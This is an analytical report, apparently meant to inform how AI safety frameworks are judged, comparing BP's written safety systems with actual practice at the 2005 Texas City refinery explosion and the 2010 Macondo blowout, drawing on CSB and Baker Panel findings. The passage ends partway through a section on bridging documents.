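# Safety management on paper and in practice at BP: Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and how to judge AI safety frameworks

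## The two accidents and the safety systems behind them

BP is an oil and gas company based in London. Two of the worst industrial accidents in recent American history happened at its sites. An explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon.

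Before both accidents, BP had a written, company-wide safety system with standards, audits and assigned duties. This was "Getting Health, Safety and Environment Right" (GHSER) until 2008, when the Operating Management System (OMS) replaced it. After both accidents, investigators found that practice differed from the documents. Developers of the most capable AI models now publish documents with a similar purpose, called frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Readers of these frameworks have roughly the same problem as readers of BP's policies in 2004, because most of the practice is not public.

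### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane components for gasoline. A 170-foot distillation tower in the unit normally held liquid six and a half feet deep, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. That morning operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the drain valve at the bottom stayed shut. A miscalibrated instrument showed the level below nine feet and falling, but by 1 p.m. it was actually 158 feet. Liquid then spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side to three relief valves. As the pipe filled, the pressure at its lower end rose from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened for six minutes and discharged into a blowdown drum, a 1950s-design vessel whose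 stack vented to the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The drum overfilled, some 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes, and the liquid evaporated into a cloud that an idling diesel pickup most likely ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, the closest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum. According to the CSB's full report, 180 people were injured and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

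### Macondo, 20 April 2010

Macondo was an exploratory well about 50 miles off Louisiana, in water almost 5,000 feet deep. Oil and gas in the rock are under pressure, and during drilling the main thing that keeps them out of the well is the weight of a column of dense fluid, the drilling mud. If the column becomes too light, oil and gas enter the well (a "kick"), and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) explains. By 20 April the drilling was over and the crew was plugging the well so that a production facility could later extract the oil. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but BP and Transocean personnel on the rig misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. The crew then removed mud from the well, and for almost an hour oil and gas flowed upward without anyone noticing. By the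 time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of sealing devices on the seafloor, gas had already passed it. The gas reached the rig and exploded. An automatic system should then have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well, but the pipe had buckled and the cutting rams could not close fully. The board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports 11 dead, 17 seriously injured and 115 evacuated. The rig sank on 22 April, and the well released oil and gas for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. Estimates of the spill ran from 3.2 to 5 million barrels; the board's later figure, 4 million, comes from a 2015 court ruling.

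BP ran the Texas City refinery itself, having acquired it in the 1999 merger with Amoco. At Macondo, BP was the operator of the well but relied on contractors to drill it. BP held 65% of the lease, designed the well, and specified the mud, the steel casing and the steps for completing the well. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned and ran the Deepwater Horizon, employed most of its crew and maintained the equipment for controlling the well. Its contract with BP called for "all reasonable means to prevent fire and blowouts", as the CSB notes. Halliburton did the cementing, and a Halliburton subsidiary monitored the well. On the day of the blowout, 126 people from 13 companies were aboard. BP's and Transocean's safety systems both applied on the rig. A bridging document is the agreement that states how an oil company's safety system and a drilling contractor's fit together.

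### Process safety, personal safety and what a safety system contains

Oil companies distinguish personal safety from process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, explained the difference. Personal safety means preventing injuries such as falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly harm one worker at a time. The hazard is usually close to the worker, and the protections are few and simple, such as training, machine guards and helmets. Process safety means preventing releases, fires, explosions and blowouts that can kill many people at once. It depends on many controls, some physical (alarms, barriers, relief valves) and some procedural (operating instructions, supervision, inspection schedules). The people at risk may have no part in any of these controls, as with the contractors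 in the Texas City trailers, who did not operate the tower.

Personal safety and process safety also call for different measurements. The standard measure of personal safety is recordable injury frequency, the number of reportable worker injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. A site with 1,000 full-time workers and ten such injuries in a year has a frequency of 1.0. This is a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure whether safeguards are working now, for example the share of equipment overdue for inspection. The Baker Panel argued that process safety especially needs leading indicators, because major accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so a count of past ones predicts little. Leading indicators can mislead too, since equipment with an up-to-date inspection still sometimes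 fails. Good personal safety results do not show that process safety is sound, but the panel found that BP had treated them as if they did.

A safety management system is the set of written policies, procedures, audits and assigned duties by which a company controls hazards. For process hazards the usual parts are:

- analysis of what could go wrong in each unit, and engineering design to match;
- inspection, testing and maintenance of equipment, including alarms;
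- operating procedures, and training in them;
- management of change, a required review of hazards before anyone alters equipment, plans, procedures or staffing;
- investigation of accidents and near misses, and audits of the whole.

The law requires much of this at refineries. Since 1992 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has required 14 such elements at plants that handle highly hazardous substances. BP added further layers, from a code of conduct and GHSER at the top, through group standards and "Golden Rules", to detailed engineering practices. The law required much less offshore. The CSB points out that before Macondo no American rule required an operator to maintain a documented safety management programme for its well operations. Companies adopted one voluntarily, so what BP's system promised about a well like Macondo was largely a commitment the company had made to itself.

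The Baker Panel sent technical consultants into BP's refineries to find out whether people followed the safety systems in practice or whether these were "paper systems". This report uses the term to mean a safety management system that exists in documents but does not govern what people do.

### A short chronology

- 29 May to 10 June 2000: a power failure, a burst steam main and a serious fire hit BP's complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, within two weeks. None caused serious injury, though HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003) credits "good fortune" for the absence of casualties. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.)
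- 23 March 2005: the Texas City explosion.
- 2 March 2006: BP operators discovered a leak from a pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *GC-2 Oil Transit Line Release* (2006) gives the volume as 212,252 gallons of crude oil and the cause as internal corrosion. A second, far smaller spill followed in August. BP's Alaskan subsidiary later admitted that it had cut corners on maintaining its pipelines, according to a federal prosecutor whom the U.S. Department of Justice quotes.
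- 16 January 2007: the Baker Panel reported on BP's five US refineries.
- 20 March 2007: the CSB issued its final report on Texas City.
- 2008: BP began to replace GHSER with OMS. In March of that year it acquired the Macondo lease.
- 20 April 2010: the Macondo blowout.

In the foreword to the Grangemouth report, a senior HSE official praised BP's GHSER policy as "good business practice and corporate governance of risk". By then BP had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over two of the three incidents, and HSE had been raising safety concerns with the site's managers before any of them happened. HSE evidently thought the policy could be good even though safety at the plant was poor.

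### Who investigated, and what they were asked to find

The inquiries had different purposes, so a finding from one cannot be treated as an answer to the question another was set. HSE and the Scottish environment agency jointly investigated Grangemouth under regulations for major hazard sites. They looked for causes and also sent a report to Scotland's public prosecutor. Two BP companies pleaded guilty in January 2002 and paid fines totalling £1 million. HSE could not publish its account until the proceedings had ended.

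At Texas City, OSHA looked for violations of its rules and found more than 300. In September 2005 it settled with BP for $21 million, a record at the time. It did not comprehensively inspect the refinery's other 29 process units, so its list of violations is not a full survey of the site. BP appointed a team of employees and contractors, led by one of its executives, John Mogford, to establish the root causes, and the team reported in December 2005. The CSB investigates causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine or regulate anyone. It modelled its Texas City investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had treated NASA's organisation as a cause alongside the physical failure. Its investigators therefore examined BP from the control room up to its management in London, and they examined OSHA's record as well.

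The Baker Panel had a different task from the other investigations. In August 2005, after another fire and a further serious incident at Texas City, the CSB urged BP's board to commission an independent review, and BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel. Under its charter, the panel was to assess corporate oversight, safety culture and safety management systems at all five of BP's US refineries. It was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event", and it was to avoid duplicating the CSB's search for root causes. The panel judged BP against a standard of excellence rather than the law, concentrated on deficiencies, and based its findings on what it saw during 2006, when BP was already making changes. Its report is therefore strong evidence about the general state of BP's refineries. People often cite it on who did what on 23 March 2005, but it provides no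 evidence about that.

Macondo drew more inquiries, including those by a National Commission, the National Academy of Engineering, BP and Transocean. The Departments of the Interior and Homeland Security convened a Joint Investigation Team in April 2010 to find the causes and recommend safer offshore practices, according to Riviera's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team releases final report*. The team combined the Coast Guard with the successor to the agency that had regulated the well, so half the team was examining its own area of responsibility. The CSB became involved only in July 2010, after leaders of a congressional committee asked it to apply what it had learned about BP at Texas City.

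The CSB could not take a full part in some of the equipment testing, and Transocean fought its subpoenas in court for years. But the delay let the CSB use court documents and Transocean records, obtained from 2013 onward, that most of the earlier inquiries did not have. Fear of litigation had also limited what BP and Transocean told the earlier investigators. The CSB's volumes of 2014 to 2016 are therefore probably a better guide to the relationship between the two companies than the earlier reports.

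### Three ways in which document and practice part

Calling something a paper system doesn't specify how the documents differed from the work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) has a chapter on the gap between "work as imagined" and "work as done", but that phrase also covers several different failures. It helps to distinguish three, because they need different remedies and leave different evidence.

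The written startup procedure at Texas City required operators to send liquid from the tower to storage, but on the day of the accident they did not. Supervisors who knew that the level instrument was faulty signed off equipment checks that had not been done. It would be slightly unfair to say that staff ignored the rules in all of this. The operator believed that he had been told not to send liquid to the storage tanks, which were in fact nearly full, and the CSB found that departures from the procedure had been normal in almost all startups since 2000. Still, the instructions existed and the people responsible for carrying them out did not follow them. An outsider could not have learned this from the procedure alone. The CSB found the pattern in computer records of earlier startups.

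In other cases the rule never reaches the site. The CSB found that BP did not apply the requirements of OMS to the Deepwater Horizon, either by amending its contract with Transocean or through the bridging document. A Transocean driller could not be expected to follow a BP standard that nobody had made part of his job. Better discipline on the rig would not fix this kind of failure, which has to be traced through the documents between head office and the worksite, including contracts, bridging documents and the plans the crew actually received.

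People can also follow a rule faithfully when the rule does not address the hazard. Crews tested the parts of the blowout preventer that they used in daily drilling every week. Those tests could not reveal that the emergency system for cutting the pipe had a miswired valve and a battery that was draining, and neither industry guidance nor federal regulation called for testing that system. (The CSB thinks that the system most likely did activate on the day, because the drained battery happened to cancel the effect of the miswiring, and that the buckled pipe defeated it. The faults show what the tests missed, and they were not what kept the well open.)

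One gap at Texas City was in the law itself. OSHA's standard requires a management of change review for new equipment but not for budget or staff cuts, both of which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thought had made the refinery less safe. The CSB asked OSHA to close this gap in 2007, but OSHA had still not done so by March 2025, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. If a rule is specific enough, a knowledgeable outsider can sometimes find such a gap by comparing its text with the hazard, without access to the company.

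## Texas City: the written rules and what was done on the unit

The restart on 23 March broke many of BP's written rules, which varied greatly in how realistic they were to follow. Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which investigators conducted 370 interviews, read more than 30,000 documents and examined control-system data from five years of start-ups.

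### Before the start-up

The tower had been out of service for a month of maintenance. BP had reason to know that restarting it was dangerous. In 1996 Amoco had analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than during normal operation.

For two years the refinery had required a pre-startup safety review after every maintenance shutdown. A technical team had to verify the alarms, instruments, procedures and training, and confirm that everyone without a job in the start-up had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior site managers then had to sign. None of this happened for the tower, because the process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know that the review applied. The written policy was still a draft marked "For Comment", but the rule seems to have been workable, since the site was already using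 it elsewhere. This omission bears most directly on the deaths, because none of the contract workers around the unit was essential to the start-up, and the trailers should have been empty if managers had carried out the review properly.

The start-up procedure also required staff to check all alarms, instruments and control valves. During the shutdown, operators had reported that the tower's level transmitter, which showed the control room how much liquid was in the tower, needed repair. They had also reported that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was unreadable. Supervisors decided there was too little time to fix the transmitter and put off the repair until after the restart. A pressure control valve failed to move when operators tried it on 26 February and again on 22 March. The supervisor who was told about this wrote no work order and later signed off all the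 control valves as working. Also on 22 March, technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. He then initialled the procedure to show the checks as complete.

It was reasonable to require working alarms before pumping flammable liquid, and a month-long shutdown was the time to test them. But the site had made the tests hard to do well. Technicians told the CSB that they had no written procedures for testing the unit's instruments. The data sheet for the level transmitter was out of date, which is probably why the transmitter was calibrated for a liquid of the wrong density. A faulty instrument could easily have passed a check against that sheet. Technicians usually tested the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the defect that probably kept the alarm from sounding on the day of the accident.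 The refinery's database of critical alarms listed this alarm as a low-level alarm on a cooling tower sump.

### The liquid level

An operator began filling the tower during the night. The procedure called for liquid up to 50% of the transmitter's range, a height of about six and a half feet, but he filled it until the transmitter read 99%. The transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and could not measure levels above nine feet. The CSB later calculated that the liquid had already reached 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout. A second, independent alarm should have sounded when the liquid rose slightly higher, but it didn't, and nobody noticed.

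When the day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m., the procedure required the valve that drained the tower to be on automatic control, holding the level at 50%. The day board operator, who ran the unit from a central control room, kept it shut, partly because of the confused instruction about the storage tanks and partly because the level had often dropped sharply in earlier start-ups. If it dropped too far, liquid would stop flowing to the furnace that heated the tower's contents, which would halt the start-up and could damage the furnace. Operators therefore kept the level high. The board operator could not recall a start-up with the level as low as 50%, and he thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

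The control-system records support his account of what was normal. The tower went through 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, and the last was the fatal one.

| Written limit | 23 March 2005 | All 19 start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid at 50% of the transmitter's range | 99% overnight, later far above the range | Above the range in 15, and for more than an hour in 8 |
| Pressure alarm at 32 pounds per square inch | 63 at the peak | Above the alarm point in 14 |
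| Heating by no more than 50°F an hour | 73°F an hour | More than 100°F an hour in most |
| Heating to 275°F | 307°F | Above 275°F in most, above 290°F in 5 |

Only one of the 19 start-ups kept the level within range and the pressure within its alarm limit. The level rose above the high alarm point 65 times and fell below the low one nine times, which suggests that crews were avoiding a low level, the danger they knew about. In the fatal start-up, the crew heated the tower more slowly than in most of the others.

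BP investigated none of the earlier 18. Engineers and supervisors said they had been unaware of the deviations, although the data were available to them. The refinery also had a computer program for recording when a unit went outside its operating limits, and refinery managers cited it to BP's corporate management as an important control. But nobody had ever activated the feature that reported these events to operations managers. Even if activated, the feature would have missed the overfilling, because no one had set an upper limit for the tower's level.

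The 50% rule was therefore hard to follow as written, since it took no account of the swings that operators had to manage. But their workaround had a serious flaw, because they could not tell how much liquid was in the tower once it rose above nine feet. Neither BP's procedure nor its training covered the danger of overfilling or the need to compare the flow into the unit with the flow out, and the control system showed the two flows on separate screens. The comparison would have helped even with bad instruments. At 10:10 a.m. the readings were 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out (in reality, probably nothing was coming out). By those readings, the unit was gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour, and the tower held about 155,000 gallons when full.

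BP's policy was to fix unworkable procedures through a management of change review. Managers instead let operators and supervisors add, edit and remove steps, or mark any step "not applicable", without a review. The procedure also did not reflect a reduction in the pressure at which the relief valves opened, and it had no instructions for a start-up that one shift began and another resumed. Its opening lines described it as a "guide", although OSHA's standard makes operating procedures mandatory. Texas City managers nevertheless certified the procedures every year as up to date and complete, so the certificates gave no sign of these problems.

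### Handover and supervision

The night operator who had filled the tower left about an hour before his shift ended. He had not marked the completed steps on the procedure, and the logbook contained one line saying roughly that the night crew had put some feed into the unit. The day board operator took over from a colleague who had not done the filling. He concluded that only the tower held liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. A meeting of shift directors had ended with the understanding that the start-up would not go ahead, because they believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the crew. No manager above the front-line supervisors acknowledged authorising the start-up.

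BP had no policy on shift handover at Texas City, only sound advice in a training document. Its Grangemouth refinery had studied the same problem in the 1990s and written a policy.

BP did have a rule on supervision, a guideline inherited from Amoco that called for experienced staff on every unit during a start-up. When the day supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, the other supervisor had very little experience of the unit and was busy with a neighbouring one. Two technicians who knew the tower well were also working there, in temporary posts that paid more. The refinery could have followed the guideline with people already on site.

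### Staffing, fatigue, training and money

The board operator was running three units at once. By BP's own assessment, this took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady operation, and a start-up adds a great deal of work. BP had merged two board opera­tor posts into one during cost cuts in 1999. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second board operator for start-ups, but managers did not apply the recommendation to the tower.

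The board operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night. The day shift's lead operator had worked 37 days in a row. The CSB estimated the board operator's accumulated sleep loss at 43.5 hours and concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident. It cited the fact that the crew kept relieving the pressure in the tower without asking what was causing it. The CSB inferred the role of fatigue from his schedule and from research on tired workers, and the misleading instruments could explain some of the same behaviour. No BP policy restricted the shutdown schedule at Texas City, which came to 84 hours a week with no days off. BP's corporate driving standard, by contrast, limited anyone who drove on company business to 80 hours of work in a week, with a continuous 24-hour break.

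Between 1998 and 2004 BP also halved the budget of the training department that served Texas City and its sister plants, from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and cut its staff from 28 to eight. Computer courses replaced much of the classroom teaching, a change the department's head described as "a business decision to minimize costs". The department had been asking for simulators since 2000, but the unit's board operators never got one. The day board operator had last taken a refresher course on starting the unit in February 2000, although a technician had tested him verbally and certified him in April 2004.

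Some of these decisions followed from targets set in London. In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive called for cash costs to fall by at least 25% within three years. The head of one BP refinery considered the cut unsafe and refused to implement it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in a single year. Its capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law fell by $33 million, or 45%. BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the Texas City manager got less than half of it restored.

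The CSB concluded that budget cuts had impaired process safety at the refinery. The evidence is strongest for staffing and training, where BP's own documents and staff cited cost as the reason. It is weaker for the broken instruments. Supervisors postponed those repairs for lack of time, and total maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A tight shutdown schedule is also partly a matter of money, but nobody has shown that a larger maintenance budget would have got the transmitter fixed.

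### Signatures for work that nobody had done

Like the supervisor who initialled the alarm checks, other staff completed the paperwork for safety requirements that they had not met. The CSB found that a "check the box" mentality was prevalent at Texas City, and BP's own consultants had used the same phrase about the refinery two months before the accident. For example, the start-up procedure required adequate staffing and the correction of any unsafe conditions, and a trainee initialled both items on his supervisor's instructions. He later acknowledged signing for many tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them.

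Records and practice also differed outside the control room. A review in 2001 called for a simulator or a programme of emergency drills, and the paperwork recorded that the site had developed the drills. Auditors found no evidence of the programme in 2003 or 2004, and the board operator's training records list a single drill. The person responsible for appraising the unit's operators reported that all the appraisals were complete, but the 2004 audit found that 25% were.

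Engineers could also rely on one unsound entry to justify another. When they reviewed the relief system, they decided that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario because the level transmitter and its alarm would prevent it. But those instruments were not on the list of safety-critical equipment, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

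The high liquid levels from the operators' workarounds at least left a trace in the control system, but false signatures hid problems from everyone who relied on the forms, including the managers whose job was to correct those problems.

### The blowdown drum

An Amoco safety standard, which BP kept in force after the merger, did not allow new blowdown drums that vented to the open air. Existing ones had to be removed when they became too small for a unit or when the site made "major modifications". In 1997 Amoco replaced this unit's entire drum and stack with similar equipment, still without a flare. BP managers said after the accident that the rule had not applied because this was a "replacement in kind". The CSB disagreed because the standard contained no such exemption and no record showed that anyone had relied on one at the time.

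Complying was technically possible, and engineers repeatedly proposed ways to do it. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have removed all such drums from the site. In early 2002 contractors designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough for this unit's discharges too. Leaving them out would save $150,000, and a refinery manager replied that the site should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Later that year engineers on another project considered connecting the drum to a flare to reduce benzene emissions. They dropped this option because budget cuts had delayed an up-to-date study of the relief valves. As the project's cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its aim to meeting the legal limit on benzene. The drum remained in place, although it had released flammable vapour at or near ground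 level six times between 1994 and 2004.

The standard was weak because it set no deadline. It took effect only when someone at the site accepted that a modification was major, and the site would then have to pay for a flare.

### The trailers

Any new structure at the refinery, including a temporary trailer, required a management of change review. For a trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, the reviewers had to analyse the risk to its occupants using an Amoco workbook. In September 2004 a team reviewed a double-wide trailer planned for the strip of land beside the unit. They noted that it would be closer than 350 feet, but none of them had been trained to use the workbook, so instead of the analysis they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and a measurement of its distance from a warehouse. Contractors moved in that November while two safety actions from the review were still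 open. The unit's superintendent never gave his approval. Early in 2005 BP placed nine more trailers there without any review. The explosion killed 12 of the 20 people in the double-wide trailer and all three in another trailer nearby.

The rule was not workable for an untrained team, but training might not have saved the contractors. Placing a trailer within 350 feet triggered an analysis but was not prohibited. The workbook averaged occupancy over a year, which understates the risk to a crowd present for a few months, and the CSB found that the workbook's figures underestimated how badly an explosion would harm people in trailers. In September 2004, the month of the review, BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, forwarded an email about some of these limitations to Texas City's process safety manager. Texas City dismissed the concern, reasoning that the checklist called for a distance of 350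 feet and that the risk of death at that distance was extremely low. This treated 350 feet as a minimum distance, although the rule did not prohibit placing trailers closer.

### BP's own investigation

A BP team under John Mogford gathered evidence jointly with three contractors and published BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report, Isomerization Unit Explosion Interim Report* (2005) seven weeks after the explosion. BP's 192-page *Fatal Accident Investigation Report, Isomerization Unit Explosion Final Report* (2005) followed on 9 December. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), the interim report named four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened, and the final report added "system (root) causes" and recommendations. BP therefore looked beyond its operators, but it put more weight than the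 CSB did on the conduct of the people running the unit. According to the CSB, BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion.

Taken literally, this is probably true. The transmitter was faulty, but it read between 78% and 97% all morning, so a drain valve on automatic control and set to 50% should have opened. The CSB agrees that the actions of operations staff were immediate causes, but it explains those actions differently. It argues that managers had taught the crew to treat the procedure as optional by leaving it out of date, letting people change it without review and accepting one irregular start-up after another. Its list of root causes begins with BP's board and senior executives and includes no operator's error.

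The start-up records make the CSB's case for organisational causes persuasive, even though it had set out to look for them. The liquid had gone above the transmitter's range in at least 14 earlier start-ups, which carelessness on one morning cannot explain. BP's argument applies to managers as well as the crew, who were not the only people with rules to follow. Managers were responsible for the pre-startup review, supervising the start-up, replacing the drum and approving the trailers, and following the rules for those tasks might also have prevented the deaths.

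BP later changed its rule on trailers. An appendix to its final report sets out a new policy that bans occupied trailers from exclusion zones, which cover any area vulnerable to an explosion, even if the trailers have to go outside the refinery. Once the zones are drawn, compliance can be checked with a map instead of a workbook.

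## BP's new safety system and why it did not govern the Macondo well

After Texas City, the Baker Panel recommended that BP build an integrated system for finding and reducing process safety risks. BP agreed, and intended OMS to be that system. In the third volume of its Macondo investigation, the CSB judged OMS more rigorous than the system it replaced, but found that BP had applied little of it to the Macondo well by April 2010.

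### What OMS required

GHSER, the older system, had set out general "expectations". Some concerned process safety, but the reports managers had to make to corporate leaders were mostly about personal safety. OMS covered both and came with detailed engineering practices. Managers of each BP operation had to identify its process hazards, assess the risks and reduce them. They had to keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong and what the company was doing about it, and update it every year. They also had to compare their operation with the OMS standards at least once a year and record the gaps.

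One of the engineering practices was layers of protection analysis, a method for testing how much each independent safeguard reduces the likelihood or severity of an accident. It is meant to check assumptions such as the assumption at Texas City that the level instruments would prevent overfilling.

BP's drilling rules under OMS also required staff to reduce every risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). No formula determines when a risk is low enough. Under the definition the CSB uses, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost, time and effort of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A safeguard is therefore still required if it costs somewhat more than it is expected to save.

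OMS applied to contractors' rigs as well as BP's own. A February 2009 planning document for BP's Gulf of Mexico drilling unit included the sentence "OMS is not an option; it is a requirement". But BP did not expect Transocean to give up its own safety system. OMS was supposed to apply to a contracted rig through BP's staff, who had to follow it when they planned and supervised a well, and through a bridging document, which had to align BP's safety system with the contractor's.

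### A late start in the Gulf

BP announced OMS in 2006, ran pilots in 2007 and began the main rollout in 2008. By 2009 it was telling the public that the rollout was 80% complete and that the Gulf of Mexico had the system by December.

The Gulf drilling unit was further behind than this suggests. *Gavels In the Gulf*, Oil & Gas IQ's trade-press series on the 2013 trial over the blowout, reports testimony from the executive who ran BP's Gulf business from 2007 to 2009. He said that BP compared its existing practice with OMS in 2008, then moved its production areas to OMS, and began on drilling in 2009. The next instalment adds that when the well blew out, BP had paused the drilling rollout during a reorganisation. A member of the drilling unit told the CSB that it had "just started this year", meaning 2010. These accounts are compatible if the unit spent 2009 mainly on paperwork, which seems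 likely, since it issued its plan for OMS in February and a local OMS manual in November.

BP planned and began drilling Macondo while it was still introducing OMS. The CSB found no evidence that BP later applied the parts of OMS that could have changed how it managed the well's risks.

### The well's risk register

BP assessed the risks at Macondo with a 2001 process called Beyond the Best, which was designed to make drilling more efficient. It defined a risk as an uncertain event that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". Staff could record a risk's effects on safety, the environment, cost and schedule, but the Macondo register left out the safety effects.

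The register included an uncontrolled well control event. The team considered only its cost and rated it "medium", which meant $1 million to $3 million. That figure was too low for a blowout, though reasonable for what the team apparently had in mind, losing the hole because of a problem such as stuck pipe. The register also listed uncertainty about the pressures in the rock, which implies that a kick was possible, but the team assumed that the crew could control it and again rated the cost as medium.

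For a risk of this size, BP's method called for further reduction only "where cost beneficial". The register put the cost of the event at no more than $3 million, so a safeguard costing more than that could not qualify, even if it removed the risk entirely. BP accepted the risk and proposed no further action. The penalties alone could have far exceeded $3 million. The maximum civil penalty for an oil spill without gross negligence was $1,100 a barrel, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). At 3.2 million barrels, one of the lower estimates of the Macondo spill, that is about $3.5 billion, more than a thousand times the register's upper figure.

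BP already had a better rule, a company-wide practice issued in 2008 for assessing health, safety and environmental risks in projects, with action plans and deadlines for reducing them. The Gulf drilling unit did not have to comply until June 2010. After the accident, the unit's former vice-president and a senior process safety engineer acknowledged that Beyond the Best did not meet the 2008 practice.

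The unit also had a warning from its own staff. In January 2010 a draft plan, based on interviews with those who managed risk, found that nobody was accountable for the process overall, that staff understood little of what OMS involved, and that registers often omitted major accidents. According to the CSB, BP completed the Macondo register later that month and did not revise it to address these problems.

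### The major-accident study and the contracted rigs

In June 2008, BP issued the Major Accident Risk process because it had concluded that ordinary risk assessment dealt poorly with very rare, very severe accidents. A study under this process starts by listing the possible major accidents at a site or group of sites and estimating how likely each is and how much harm it would do. It then examines the controls that would prevent each accident or limit its effects. BP aimed to reduce the total risk steadily, and the head of each operation was accountable for completing the study.

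In January 2010 the Gulf drilling unit identified loss of well control as one of its two highest major-accident risks. On BP's scale of health, safety and environmental harm, both risks ranked at least as severe as an accident that could kill three or more people. The same unit was using a risk register that listed the cost of a well control event at Macondo as no more than $3 million.

BP classed the Deepwater Horizon as "high risk" but did not study it or any other contracted rig. The resulting action plans, which included tools to check whether safeguards worked, applied only to rigs that BP owned. In early 2010 it owned one drilling rig in the Gulf, Thunder Horse, and Transocean operated the rest. The CSB concluded that contracted rigs carried most of BP's blowout risk. That conclusion is based on who was doing the drilling, because BP had not calculated the risk for each rig.

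Where a contractor did the work, the process required BP only to "endeavor" to carry out a study with the contractor's cooperation, so a refusal by Transocean would have given BP an excuse for not completing one. But the CSB describes no such refusal.

A joint study could have drawn on Transocean's experience. In a 2009 report on well control, Transocean described riser unloading as "the biggest concern" among areas for improvement. The riser is the pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer on the seafloor. Gas that enters it expands as it rises and can throw the riser's contents onto the rig within minutes. Transocean had experienced six such events in a year. It recommended that crews treat every sign of a kick as a real kick and close the well quickly. This advice addressed what happened at Macondo, where gas entered the riser before the crew closed the blowout preventer.

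BP's Gulf managers had also seen a plan for working with contractors on risk. In May 2008 the drilling unit's leaders and its new vice-president attended a presentation on major accidents, prompted partly by the Baker Panel's report. It noted that deepwater drilling relies heavily on crews to intervene by hand, and proposed that BP and its contractors review their risks together using bowtie diagrams. These show the accident in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the safeguards marked along each path. A table would then assign each safeguard to BP or the contractor, and BP would change existing agreements where necessary. The presentation gave BP's wells team ultimate responsibility for managing the risk.

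Staff proposed a work plan that same month, but the CSB found little evidence that BP pursued the part involving contractors. BP did not officially introduce bowties even for its own staff until January 2010, and no document shows that either company used them at Macondo. BP's Gulf managers must have known that safety on a contracted rig depended on dividing up the safeguards, because the presentation had shown them how to do it two years earlier.

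### Training and incident reports

The Drilling and Well Operations Practice, issued in October 2008, contained BP's detailed rules for drilling under OMS. BP required all staff and contractors on its wells to know these rules. Yet it did not begin training its well site leaders in the Gulf, its senior representatives on the rigs, until 14 and 15 April 2010, less than a week before the Macondo well blew out on 20 April.

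BP's staff knew some of the practice before then, since they had submitted management of change requests when they wanted to depart from parts of it. But they seem not to have known other parts, including the rule that every well control incident be reported in BP's electronic system. OMS also required an investigation that looked for underlying causes and set deadlines for fixing them.

On 8 March 2010 Macondo had a kick, and the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond. BP did not enter an incident report in the system or begin a formal investigation. One of its supervisors for the well later said that entering such incidents "was not the normal process" in the deepwater Gulf and that he had not known it was required. BP missed an opportunity to ask why the crew had been slow, six weeks before a kick that went unnoticed for almost an hour.

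### One rule traced from group policy to the rig

The drilling practice included a rule on who should do what when a well starts to flow. Tracing this rule through each level of BP shows where it stopped.

The practice required BP and the drilling contractor to prepare a bridging document on well control (preventing, detecting and stopping kicks). An unofficial copy in Oilfield Wiki's *General requirements* gives the purpose as a "clear understanding of responsibilities" and of which procedures to use. The rule was practical, since the companies only had to agree in advance and write down the result.

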